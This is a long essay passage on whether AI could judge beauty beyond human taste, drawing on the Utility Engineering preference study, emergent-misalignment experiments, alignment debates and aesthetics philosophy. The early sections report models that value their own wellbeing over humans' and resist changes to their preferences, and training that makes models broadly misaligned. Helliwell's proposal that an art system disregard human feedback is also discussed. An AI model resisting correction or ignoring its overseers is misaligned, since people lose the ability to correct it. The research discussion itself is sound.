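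### Preferences that grow more consistent with scale

Some evidence suggests that language models already have preferences their developers did not choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on a set of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two outcomes at a time and made it choose the one it preferred, presenting each pair in both orders. From the choices they estimated each outcome's utility, a number that represents how much the model prefers it. They used the formula

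P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies from one choice to another, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If x has an average of 1.0 and y of 0.2, with variations of 0.6 and 0.8, the model should choose x about 79 per cent of the time.

Such numbers describe a model well only if its choices form a consistent ranking. A model that prefers the parrot to a bicycle, the bicycle to a holiday, and the holiday to the parrot has no such ranking. Coin flips would produce a cycle like this in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one less than 1 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' choices fitted the formula better, and that the researchers could read much of the ranking from the models' internal activity. When answering open questions, such as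 which painting they would save from a fire, larger models more often named the option with the highest estimated utility, and the largest did so just over 60 per cent of the time.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Its developers presumably wanted neither preference. Larger models were also less likely to accept future changes to their preferences. This would matter for any plan, like Silver and Sutton's, that relies on people correcting a system's aims. Mazeika and colleagues add that the finding does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

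This challenges the argument that a system's values are simply the ones people rewarded, but it is weaker evidence that the values have any source besides people. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preferences became more similar, which they suspect comes from training on overlapping data. Overlapping data may also be why the vision models agreed about K-pop videos.

There are also reasons to doubt how much the choices reveal. A model can be consistent about something irrelevant, such as the length of a description. The models had to answer "A" or "B", so they could not reply that two lives mattered equally. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. They think the hidden pattern reveals more, but one could equally argue that the considered answer is a better guide to the model's values, as it often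 is with people.

The exchange rates between lives need careful interpretation. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving N people with the formula a ln N + b. If a is the same for both countries, the number of American lives that equals one Japanese life is e^(g/a), where g is the gap between the two values of b. When g is 0.23, this number is about 1.3 if a is 1, but about 10 if a is 0.1. If a model's utilities depend little on the number of people saved, a small preference for one country's name can therefore make it appear to value some lives ten times as much as others. This would still be a fault, but a different one from valuing American lives less.

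People can still change these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on profiles from US census data. The training reduced the model's political bias, including in situations it had not trained on.

### Training a model on unpopular taste

Changing one kind of preference can change others unexpectedly. In "emergent misalignment", training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. Earlier experiments caused this with false medical advice, for instance. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, noticed that the resulting models also tended to like music, art and atmospheres that most people dislike. He wanted to know whether training a model to have such tastes would also make it misaligned.

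Woodruff used Claude Sonnet 4 to generate more preferences from some of these unpopular ones. He then built training examples in which a user asks an open question about taste and the assistant replies with an unpopular preference. Nothing in the examples was obviously harmful. After training on them, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time on questions from the original research on emergent misalignment.

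Expressing opinions of any kind might have caused the change, so Woodruff trained another copy on popular preferences, stated in the same contexts and just as forcefully. That copy gave noticeably fewer misaligned answers. Unpopular preferences still had the effect when the assistant stated them mildly and explained them at length. He found similar results with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from another developer.

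*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers part of an explanation for such effects. It reports that models can learn to behave badly only on the narrow task, but that a general change in behaviour is more stable and efficient. In Woodruff's experiment, training may have moved the model towards a character who likes such things, bringing in the character's morals along with the taste. In an interview with Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans describes a similar case. His team trained a model on 90 harmless facts about an unnamed person, such as a favourite composer. The model connected the facts to Adolf Hitler and began to identify as him.

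A reader of Woodruff's post offered another explanation, that the model might have learned to give unpopular answers of every kind, since accordion polka remixes and the theory that the Earth is flat are both unpopular. The reader proposed testing the model on opinions that are unpopular but decent, such as Claude's earlier statement that "follow your passion" is poor career advice. A model that had become contrary should keep saying this, while one that had become malicious might start giving that advice.

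On either explanation, the model's departure from popular taste still followed patterns in human writing. Liking accordion music does not make anyone cruel, so if the model connected odd taste with bad character, it probably learned a human stereotype. The experiment also suggests that trying to give a machine taste beyond our own by rewarding it for liking what people dislike may damage its moral judgement without improving its taste.

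### Human concepts and human values

People disagree about what these patterns mean for more capable systems. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth gives a reason for some optimism in his 2020 essay *Alignment by Default*. A system that predicts a lot of data needs concepts that summarise the world efficiently. "Tree" is one, because knowing that something is a tree helps to predict its leaves, roots and shade. Human values may be another, since they help to predict much of what people do. If so, a system could acquire the concept just by learning to predict. Later training would only have to direct the system towards a concept it already had, which people's labels could do even if some were wrong.

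The system might learn what people mean by their labels and ignore the labels' errors, like the honest reporter in the problem of the diamond and the vault. This would be very useful for moving beyond human judgement, but Wentworth put the chance of success at only about 10 per cent. With enough training, a system may instead learn to predict the labels themselves, including their mistakes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, they accept that training on human data makes human concepts more prominent in a model, but they think this "doesn't help much". To predict what people write, a model has to learn about cruelty as well as kindness. They expect its drives to come from a complicated mixture of internal forces, in which a human concept might have some tangled influence. They think human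 data could make a model far more likely to care about the right things in exactly the right way, but that this target is so narrow that the model would still be very unlikely to hit it by accident.

Woodruff's experiment gives some support to both sides. The trained model's bad answers were recognisably bad in human terms, which fits Wentworth's idea that human concepts come naturally to such systems. But a short course of training on taste changed the model's behaviour, probably without removing its knowledge of right and wrong, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's distinction between knowing a concept and caring about it. Mazeika and colleagues' results are also mixed. The models shared a ranking that probably came from human writing, but it included preferences that few people would defend.

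None of these experiments tested a system that could pursue its aims without human correction, which is the case Yudkowsky and Soares fear most. If they are right, such a system would easily move away from human values, but that alone would not make its values better than ours.

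## Beauty and music beyond human comprehension

A system could move away from human taste as well as human values. Suppose the melody system ranks a new piece above everything by Bach, and even expert listeners hear no beauty in it. The system may be faulty, or the piece may have a beauty that people cannot perceive. The obstacle could be in the listeners' senses, their memory or their concepts, and "cannot" means something different in each case.

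### What a listener might lack

People hear sounds of between about 20 and 20,000 vibrations a second, or hertz (Hz), and notes that follow one another too fast blur together. They would hear nothing of a one-minute piece that had 500 notes a second, all between 40,000 and 80,000 Hz. But anyone with a good enough recording could play it 64 times more slowly. Halving a frequency lowers a note by an octave, so the piece would drop six octaves, to between 625 and 1,250 Hz, and about eight notes would arrive each second. The musical intervals would stay the same, because they depend on the ratios between frequencies. Naturalists already listen to bats by slowing down recordings of their calls.

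Slowing the piece down would let the ear follow it but would make it harder to remember, because it would last 64 minutes. A theme that originally came back after 45 seconds would come back after 48 minutes, when many listeners would have forgotten it.

In a hypothetical five-hour piano piece of 50,000 notes, every passage after the first hour answers the one 10,000 notes earlier. The system ranks the piece highly because of how these answers fit together, though any single minute sounds ordinary. A teacher could play two matching passages back to back, and a student with the score could check every match. But the student could not hear hundreds of them as one shape, much as a listener who knows that a piece follows the digits of pi still cannot hear a wrong digit.

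Human listeners may already miss some of what composers write. In a 1987 experiment, the musicologist Nicholas Cook had music students listen to pieces that ended in their opening key and to altered versions that ended in a different one. The change had little effect on the students' ratings of pieces longer than about a minute, although theorists had long treated the return to the opening key as essential to a large work.

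A piece could also be short, slow and easy to remember, and people could still fail to understand it because they lack a concept. The World Economic Forum's *Why humans might stop artificial intelligence producing the next Beethoven*, a 2016 article by a classical pianist, gives an example from human music. Beethoven's piano sonata Opus 110 seems to have the usual three movements, but the second runs straight into the third, where a lament turns into a fugue, returns, and gives way to the fugue again. The pianist wonders whether the sonata has two movements, six or something in between, and thinks there is no answer. Somebody who had never heard a sonata might enjoy the sounds without noticing that the division into movements is unclear.

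The philosopher Kendall Walton made a related point in 1970. He imagined a society that has no painting but makes "guernicas", which are reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* moulded into various hills and ridges. People there would see Picasso's painting as a flat guernica, and might find it lifeless even though we find it violent.

Suppose AI systems have written ten thousand pieces of music for one another in a style that no person has followed, and every piece resolves a certain kind of passage in the same way. A new piece resolves it differently, and the systems rank that moment above everything else in the style. A human listener hears a pleasant tune and doesn't notice the change. People could probably learn to hear it, since they learn to hear unfamiliar musical traditions by listening to a lot of them. Learning would be harder if the convention depended on how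 forty features of the music related to one another at once. Chess grandmasters did learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but the researchers had first removed the ones that were hard to teach.

"Beyond human comprehension" often means beyond a person who has not had the right recording or enough lessons. The strongest case is the five-hour piece. Even if Deutsch is right that people can understand anything a machine understands, they could understand this piece completely and still not be able to hear it.

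### Music for monkeys

Tastes in sound differ between species. In *Nonhuman Primates Prefer Slow Tempos but Dislike Music Overall* (2007), Josh McDermott and Marc Hauser put cotton-top tamarins and marmosets, two kinds of small South American monkey, in a maze with two arms. A different sound played in each arm, so the time a monkey spent in each arm measured its preference. The monkeys preferred slow tempos to fast ones. But when they could choose between silence and slow music, including a lullaby, they chose silence, whereas people who took a similar test chose the music.

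Charles Snowdon and David Teie then tried music designed for the monkeys, in *Affective Responses in Tamarins Elicited by Species-Specific Music* (2010). Teie, a cellist and composer, wrote some short pieces using features of the calls tamarins make when threatened, and others using features of the calls they make in friendly contact. The tamarins mostly ignored human music. After the threat-based pieces they became more agitated, and after the friendly ones they moved less and seemed calmer.

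The tamarins may only have been reacting to something that sounded like another tamarin, in which case the study is evidence about alarm and comfort more than about taste. Choosing silence over a lullaby also doesn't show that they judged the lullaby to be bad. But by studying what moved the tamarins, Teie managed to write music for listeners whose reactions he did not share, which is roughly how a song generator makes music for people.

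Snowdon and Teie could tell that the music had worked because people can distinguish a calm monkey from a frightened one. A machine might rank a piece highly without doing anything else that people would recognise as enjoying it.

### Values that people cannot yet grasp

Transhumanists want people to be free to extend their abilities with technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Transhumanist Values* (2003) that people probably know only a small part of what is worth experiencing. He compared us with chimpanzees, which lack the mental capacity to understand what human life is like, and thought we may be equally unable to imagine the lives of greatly enhanced people.

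Bostrom used Lewis's theory, which defines values by what we would want to want under ideal conditions, to explain how something we cannot appreciate could already be a value for us. Under this theory, a five-hour piece of music that bores you is a value for you today if you would come to want it once your memory could hold it. Bostrom concluded that people can explore such values without giving up the ones they have.

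It is hard to know what an enhancement has changed. Suppose one operation extends a listener's memory, and another extends her memory and also makes her fond of anything long. After either operation, she loves a long piece of music. Her opinion is good evidence of the music's beauty only if the operation left her preferences alone. Memory and preference may be too closely connected in the brain for a surgeon to change one without the other.

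Arielli (2024), in *Made by and for humans?*, considers machines with aesthetic preferences of their own, whereas Bostrom was writing about people who change themselves. Arielli suggests that future systems might have drives and goals, and could seek something like the best balance between the familiar and the uncertain. They might then create forms of beauty with levels of complexity "not designed for human consumption".

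Arielli's main comparison is with Arnold Schoenberg, who composed from rows that use each of the twelve notes of the scale once. A composer can reverse a row, turn it upside down, or do both, and can start each version on any of the twelve notes, which gives up to 48 forms. Only a small and mostly well-trained audience enjoys this music. Arielli imagines systems that write music as inaccessible to ordinary listeners as Schoenberg's, or novels as dense as James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*. Developers might then add a setting for complexity, give people chances to develop the taste, or have the system simplify its work, as a chess program can play below its strength for a weaker opponent.

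Some people have learned to like Schoenberg's music, so the comparison with it supports the idea of a difficult human taste better than that of a non-human one. Complexity is also a poor sign of merit. Notes chosen by rolling dice are harder to predict than Schoenberg's, but that is no reason to think they are beautiful. The comparison with chess also has a weakness, because a program that plays below its strength is still playing chess, while a simplified version of the five-hour piece might leave out the relations that the system valued.

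Arielli calls these scenarios speculative and notes that many critics see the opposite happening, as systems learn average preferences and produce generic kitsch.

### Whether art needs alignment

In *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem* (2024), and at greater length in her doctoral thesis, *Art-ificial* (2022), Helliwell argues that in art we should not want AI to share all our values. She begins with principles that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed for safe AI: a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, and it should start out unsure what they are and learn them from people's behaviour. These principles aren't limited to moral preferences, so they apply to art as well.

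She then argues that a machine's aesthetic values are likely to differ from ours, because current systems respond to different features of an image. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues showed a neural network the outline of a cat filled with the texture of elephant skin. People would call the picture a cat, but the network classified it as an elephant. Helliwell reasons that if a system relies more on texture than shape when it classifies pictures, it may also do so when it judges them aesthetically.

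This evidence is dated. In 2023 Google reported that a much larger vision model, ViT-22B, relied on shape in 87 per cent of such conflicts, compared with about 96 per cent for people. Relying on different cues also need not lead to different tastes. If one person recognises a friend by her walk and another by her voice, they can still be equally pleased to see her.

Helliwell argues against full alignment using examples from the history of art. Van Gogh had little success in his lifetime. When Picasso showed *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* to his friends, they were baffled or hostile, and Matisse seems to have suspected a hoax at his expense. A human artist can carry on despite such a reception, but a system built on Russell's principles would take it as evidence of failure and switch to something more popular.

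She therefore supports one of several positions on alignment that the philosopher Martin Peterson distinguished:

| Peterson's thesis | What an AI system should do | Helliwell's view of it for art |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Share the values people actually hold at the time | Ties new art to present taste |
| Weak | Put human values first whenever they clash with others | Rejects a new aesthetic value whenever it conflicts with an old one |
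| Moderate | Share some of the values people hold at the time | Leaves room for new aesthetic values |

To apply the moderate thesis, she suggests that an art-making system should ignore frowns, bad reviews and poor sales, and change course only if people do something drastic, such as trying to switch it off.

Van Gogh and Picasso are good reasons to let a system depart from present taste. But people eventually came to admire both, so these examples don't show that anyone would gain from art that people could never appreciate. We also remember the rejected artists whom later generations came to admire and forget the others. If two in every thousand rejected works eventually won admirers, a system that persisted with all of them would produce 998 works that nobody ever wanted for every two that somebody did. The World Economic Forum article similarly predicts that occasional brilliance will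 be lost in vast quantities of unwanted music that nobody has time to go through.

Helliwell makes an exception for creativity in general, where she does want machines to share our values. If people could not see the value in what a system made, they might not notice that it had become creative, and so might miss its growing ability to do harm. This is hard to reconcile with her view of art, because people may also fail to notice the creativity of a system that is free to make art they see no value in.

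In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Alice Helliwell*, Helliwell said she could not conceive of what new aesthetic values AI might reveal. Her nearest example was the weirdness of earlier AI images, with their extra fingers and misplaced features. People enjoyed these images partly because no human artist would have made those mistakes. But it was people who found them interesting, while the systems were presumably aiming at ordinary hands.

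A different worry is that people would have little reason to want such art even if machines could make it. In *Synthetic Disenchantment* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the philosopher Julia Minarik defends valuing human creative work above that of current AI. She imagines two red canvases that look exactly alike, one by a person and one by an image generator. She thinks the human canvas can be worth more, because when we call a work creative we are partly judging what its maker did, and the two makers did different things.

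She prefers what the human did for two reasons. First, we learn little about what we might do ourselves from an image generator's choices, because it turns random dots into a picture by removing noise step by step, which nobody could do by hand. We learn more from another person's Polaroid, since we could go out and take one. Second, people build a shared world by showing one another what they have found, and a machine that takes no pleasure in its discoveries is not taking part.

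Both reasons would count even more heavily against music that nobody could follow. Listeners could not work out what the composer had done, and could hardly share the composer's excitement about it. But Minarik explains only why such work would matter less to us, and she accepts that it might have a value we cannot reach. People also enjoy birdsong, which no one made for them as part of a shared project. And grandmasters learned useful moves from a program that calculates in a way they never could, so unfamiliar methods can produce useful results.

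### Whether it would still be beauty

All of these arguments assume that a machine's verdicts could be about beauty even when we disagree with them. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to doubt that such disagreement can be very extensive. He argued that if we could translate nothing that a creature uttered, we would have no reason to think it was speaking. This was an objection to the view, held by many earlier writers, that other cultures or creatures might think in concepts that nobody could translate into ours. To interpret anyone, we have to assume that they agree with us about a great deal. For example, we learn that a foreign word means "rain" by noticing that people say it when it rains, which works only if they are usually right about the weather.

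The same reasoning applies to a machine that scores music. If its scores had no connection with anything people find beautiful, in any style or at any length, we would have no more reason to label them "beauty" than "wear on the loudspeaker". Kant would object even if the scores matched human taste, since he thought that a judgement of beauty requires a feeling of pleasure. Davidson's argument applies even if a machine could judge without feeling anything.

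A defender of non-human beauty can reply that a system's judgements need only partly overlap with ours to count as judgements of beauty. Suppose the system agrees with trained listeners about which piece is better in 85 per cent of pairs of short songs, 75 per cent of pairs of sonatas, and 50 per cent of pairs of five-hour pieces, which is no better than chance. Its agreement about songs is a reason to say that it judges beauty, and it may be applying the same standard to pieces that are too long for people to follow.

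The philosopher Thomas Nagel made a similar reply to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people who never develop mentally beyond the age of nine. They could talk with us about many things but could never understand general relativity, and it would be absurd for them to conclude that nothing lay beyond their understanding. We might be in the same position relative to some other mind.

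The overlap between the system's judgements and ours justifies the word "beauty", but it does not show that the system is right where it differs from us. A faulty scorer could produce the same three percentages, because it would have had few human ratings of five-hour pieces to learn from. Davidson also argued that when we can only partly interpret someone, there is no clear line between their having different beliefs and their having different concepts. So when the system and the listeners disagree about a long piece, there may be no fact about whether they disagree about beauty or are judging slightly different things.

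Even values that largely overlap with ours could lead to strange results. In an example Helliwell quotes, Yudkowsky imagined aliens who share almost all human values but are much harder to bore. They might spend most of their resources repeating one perfect experience with tiny changes in the colours. We could understand exactly what they enjoyed and why, and still think they were wasting their time.

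### Predicting later taste from music before 1770

One way to test a system's taste is to see whether people eventually come to share it. The question in the World Economic Forum article is whether a system trained on all Western music from before 1770, when Beethoven was born, could produce anything as radical as his work. The pianist thinks that a machine that has heard Beethoven can easily imitate him, but that getting from Haydn to the Fifth Symphony, whose first movement grows out of four notes, is a much harder problem.

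It would be difficult to judge what such a system composed. Modern listeners can hear what is good about Beethoven because two centuries of later music have taught them how. They would recognise the quality of a new piece like his Fifth, but no later tradition would have prepared them for music that went in another direction, perhaps towards intervals smaller than a semitone. They might call it noise, rightly or wrongly, as many of Beethoven's contemporaries did of his music.

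Researchers could more easily test the system as a judge. They could give it pairs of works first performed between 1800 and 1830, without names or dates, and ask which work in each pair is better. Suppose that in 60 per cent of the pairs, critics of the time preferred the work that orchestras now play more often, and that the system prefers it in 72 per cent. The system, having learned only from older music, would then have matched later human taste more closely than those critics did.

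Keeping later taste out of the training data would be hard. In 1770 Johann Sebastian Bach had been dead for twenty years, and few people outside musical circles knew much of his work. His public revival came in the nineteenth century, helped by Felix Mendelssohn's performance of the *St Matthew Passion* in 1829. A modern collection of music from before 1770 contains so much Bach because later generations admired him, and a system trained on it would learn which older music the nineteenth century came to value. The researchers would have to restore the proportions of 1770, including many pieces that are now lost.

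The number of performances is also an imperfect measure of quality, since orchestras play Beethoven partly because audiences already know him. Even a perfect result would not address the question of a non-human standard, because the correct answers would again come from human listeners.

The World Economic Forum article also raises the practical difficulty that people decide which systems keep running. Unlike Beethoven, who could ignore his critics, a model cannot prevent people from retraining it. If an AI had written the Fifth Symphony, an executive might have called it promising and then had the model adjusted until it produced something easier to sell.

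### Teaching people to hear what they missed

Instead of waiting a century for listeners to change their minds, researchers could try teaching them what the system responds to in pieces they dislike but it ranks highly. If the listeners came to like the pieces, that alone would prove little, because people tend to grow fonder of anything they hear often, and a good teacher can make almost any piece sound interesting.

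The researchers would therefore need a comparison group that gets equally enthusiastic lessons on pieces that both the system and the listeners rank low. Suppose the average score rises from 3 to 6 out of 10 for the system's favourites and from 3 to 5 for the comparison pieces. Familiarity and good teaching probably account for two points of the favourites' rise, and only the remaining point suggests that the favourites had more to offer.

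The researchers could also test whether the students had learned to hear anything, just as finding the key in Hume's story proved that the two men had tasted iron and leather. If the system values a hidden relation between passages, the researchers could alter a few notes to break it and ask the students which version is intact. Students who could tell without the score would have gained a real ability, though they might still find the relation dull.

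If the lessons worked, the system would have been ahead of its listeners but not beyond them, because people could come to share its standard. If they failed, the piece might have no beauty, the teachers might have been bad, or no human memory might be able to hold what matters in it. The grandmasters could test AlphaZero's ideas on the board, but a music student who cannot hear the point of a piece has no way to find out whether there is one.

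### Agreement between systems

Several systems might rank the same unfamiliar pieces highly. If three systems each picked their ten favourites from a thousand pieces at random, a given piece would have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being on all three lists, and the chance of the lists sharing any piece at all would be about 1 in 1,000. Even one shared favourite would therefore suggest a common cause.

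The vision models may have agreed about K-pop videos because they learned from similar human data. Researchers could reduce this problem by training three systems, preferably of different designs, one on European music, another on Indian music and a third on birdsong alone. If all three favoured the same pieces, it would be hard to explain their agreement as a taste copied from the same people.

But systems can also share faults. Helliwell mentions an experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, published in 2014, in which changes too small for people to see made a neural network classify a picture of a dog as an ostrich. The researchers also found that pictures altered to fool one network often fooled others that had learned from different sets of examples. Separately trained networks can therefore make the same mistake. People can catch this one by looking at the picture, but they have no comparable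 check when several networks classify a piece of music as beautiful and nobody can hear why.

Three systems might also converge on a simple property that any learning program can easily detect, such as regular repetition. That standard would be independent of human taste, but it might have nothing to do with beauty.

### Looking inside the system

To find out which of these explanations is right, researchers could examine what a verdict depends on inside the system. *Machine Neuroaesthetics Is Advancing Computational Creativity*, a 2026 position paper by Hu, proposes a field of research for this. Scientists who study the brain's response to art have often used artificial networks to predict it. Hu wants to apply the same methods to generative models, to study how they represent beauty, emotion and interest.

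The main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers look at what makes a feature active, then turn it up or down and see whether the output changes. Hu cites studies that found features for genre, timbre and instrument in music models. Other studies found emotion concepts in language models, arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions, from pleasant to unpleasant and from calm to excited. Hu does not claim that the models feel anything.

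Researchers could test which of the system's features raise the five-hour piece's score. If the score falls when they turn down a feature for loudness or recording quality, the system is probably overrating a superficial property. It would be more interesting if the score depended on a feature that tracks relations between distant passages. Researchers could then have the system write new pieces with more of these relations and see whether it ranks them higher too.

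This would tell them what the system responds to, but not whether that is worth responding to. They would also find it easiest to recognise features that people already have names for, and a truly non-human standard might be spread over thousands of features that nobody can describe. Hu proposes checking what researchers find inside a model against human responses. This makes sense for a tool meant to help people create, but a feature that matched no human response would fail the check. Hu also thinks that models take their sense of beauty from the human culture they learn from. If so, most of what researchers find will be a version of something human, perhaps in unfamiliar combinations.

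The case for non-human beauty would be strongest if the feature that raises the five-hour piece's score were one that people partly share. Suppose it is also active whenever a theme returns in a three-minute song, at the moments listeners enjoy most. The system would then be responding to something people love, on a scale they cannot hear. That would be a good reason to call its score a judgement of beauty, but it would not show that the longer piece is more beautiful, because more of something people enjoy is not always better, as with sugar in tea.
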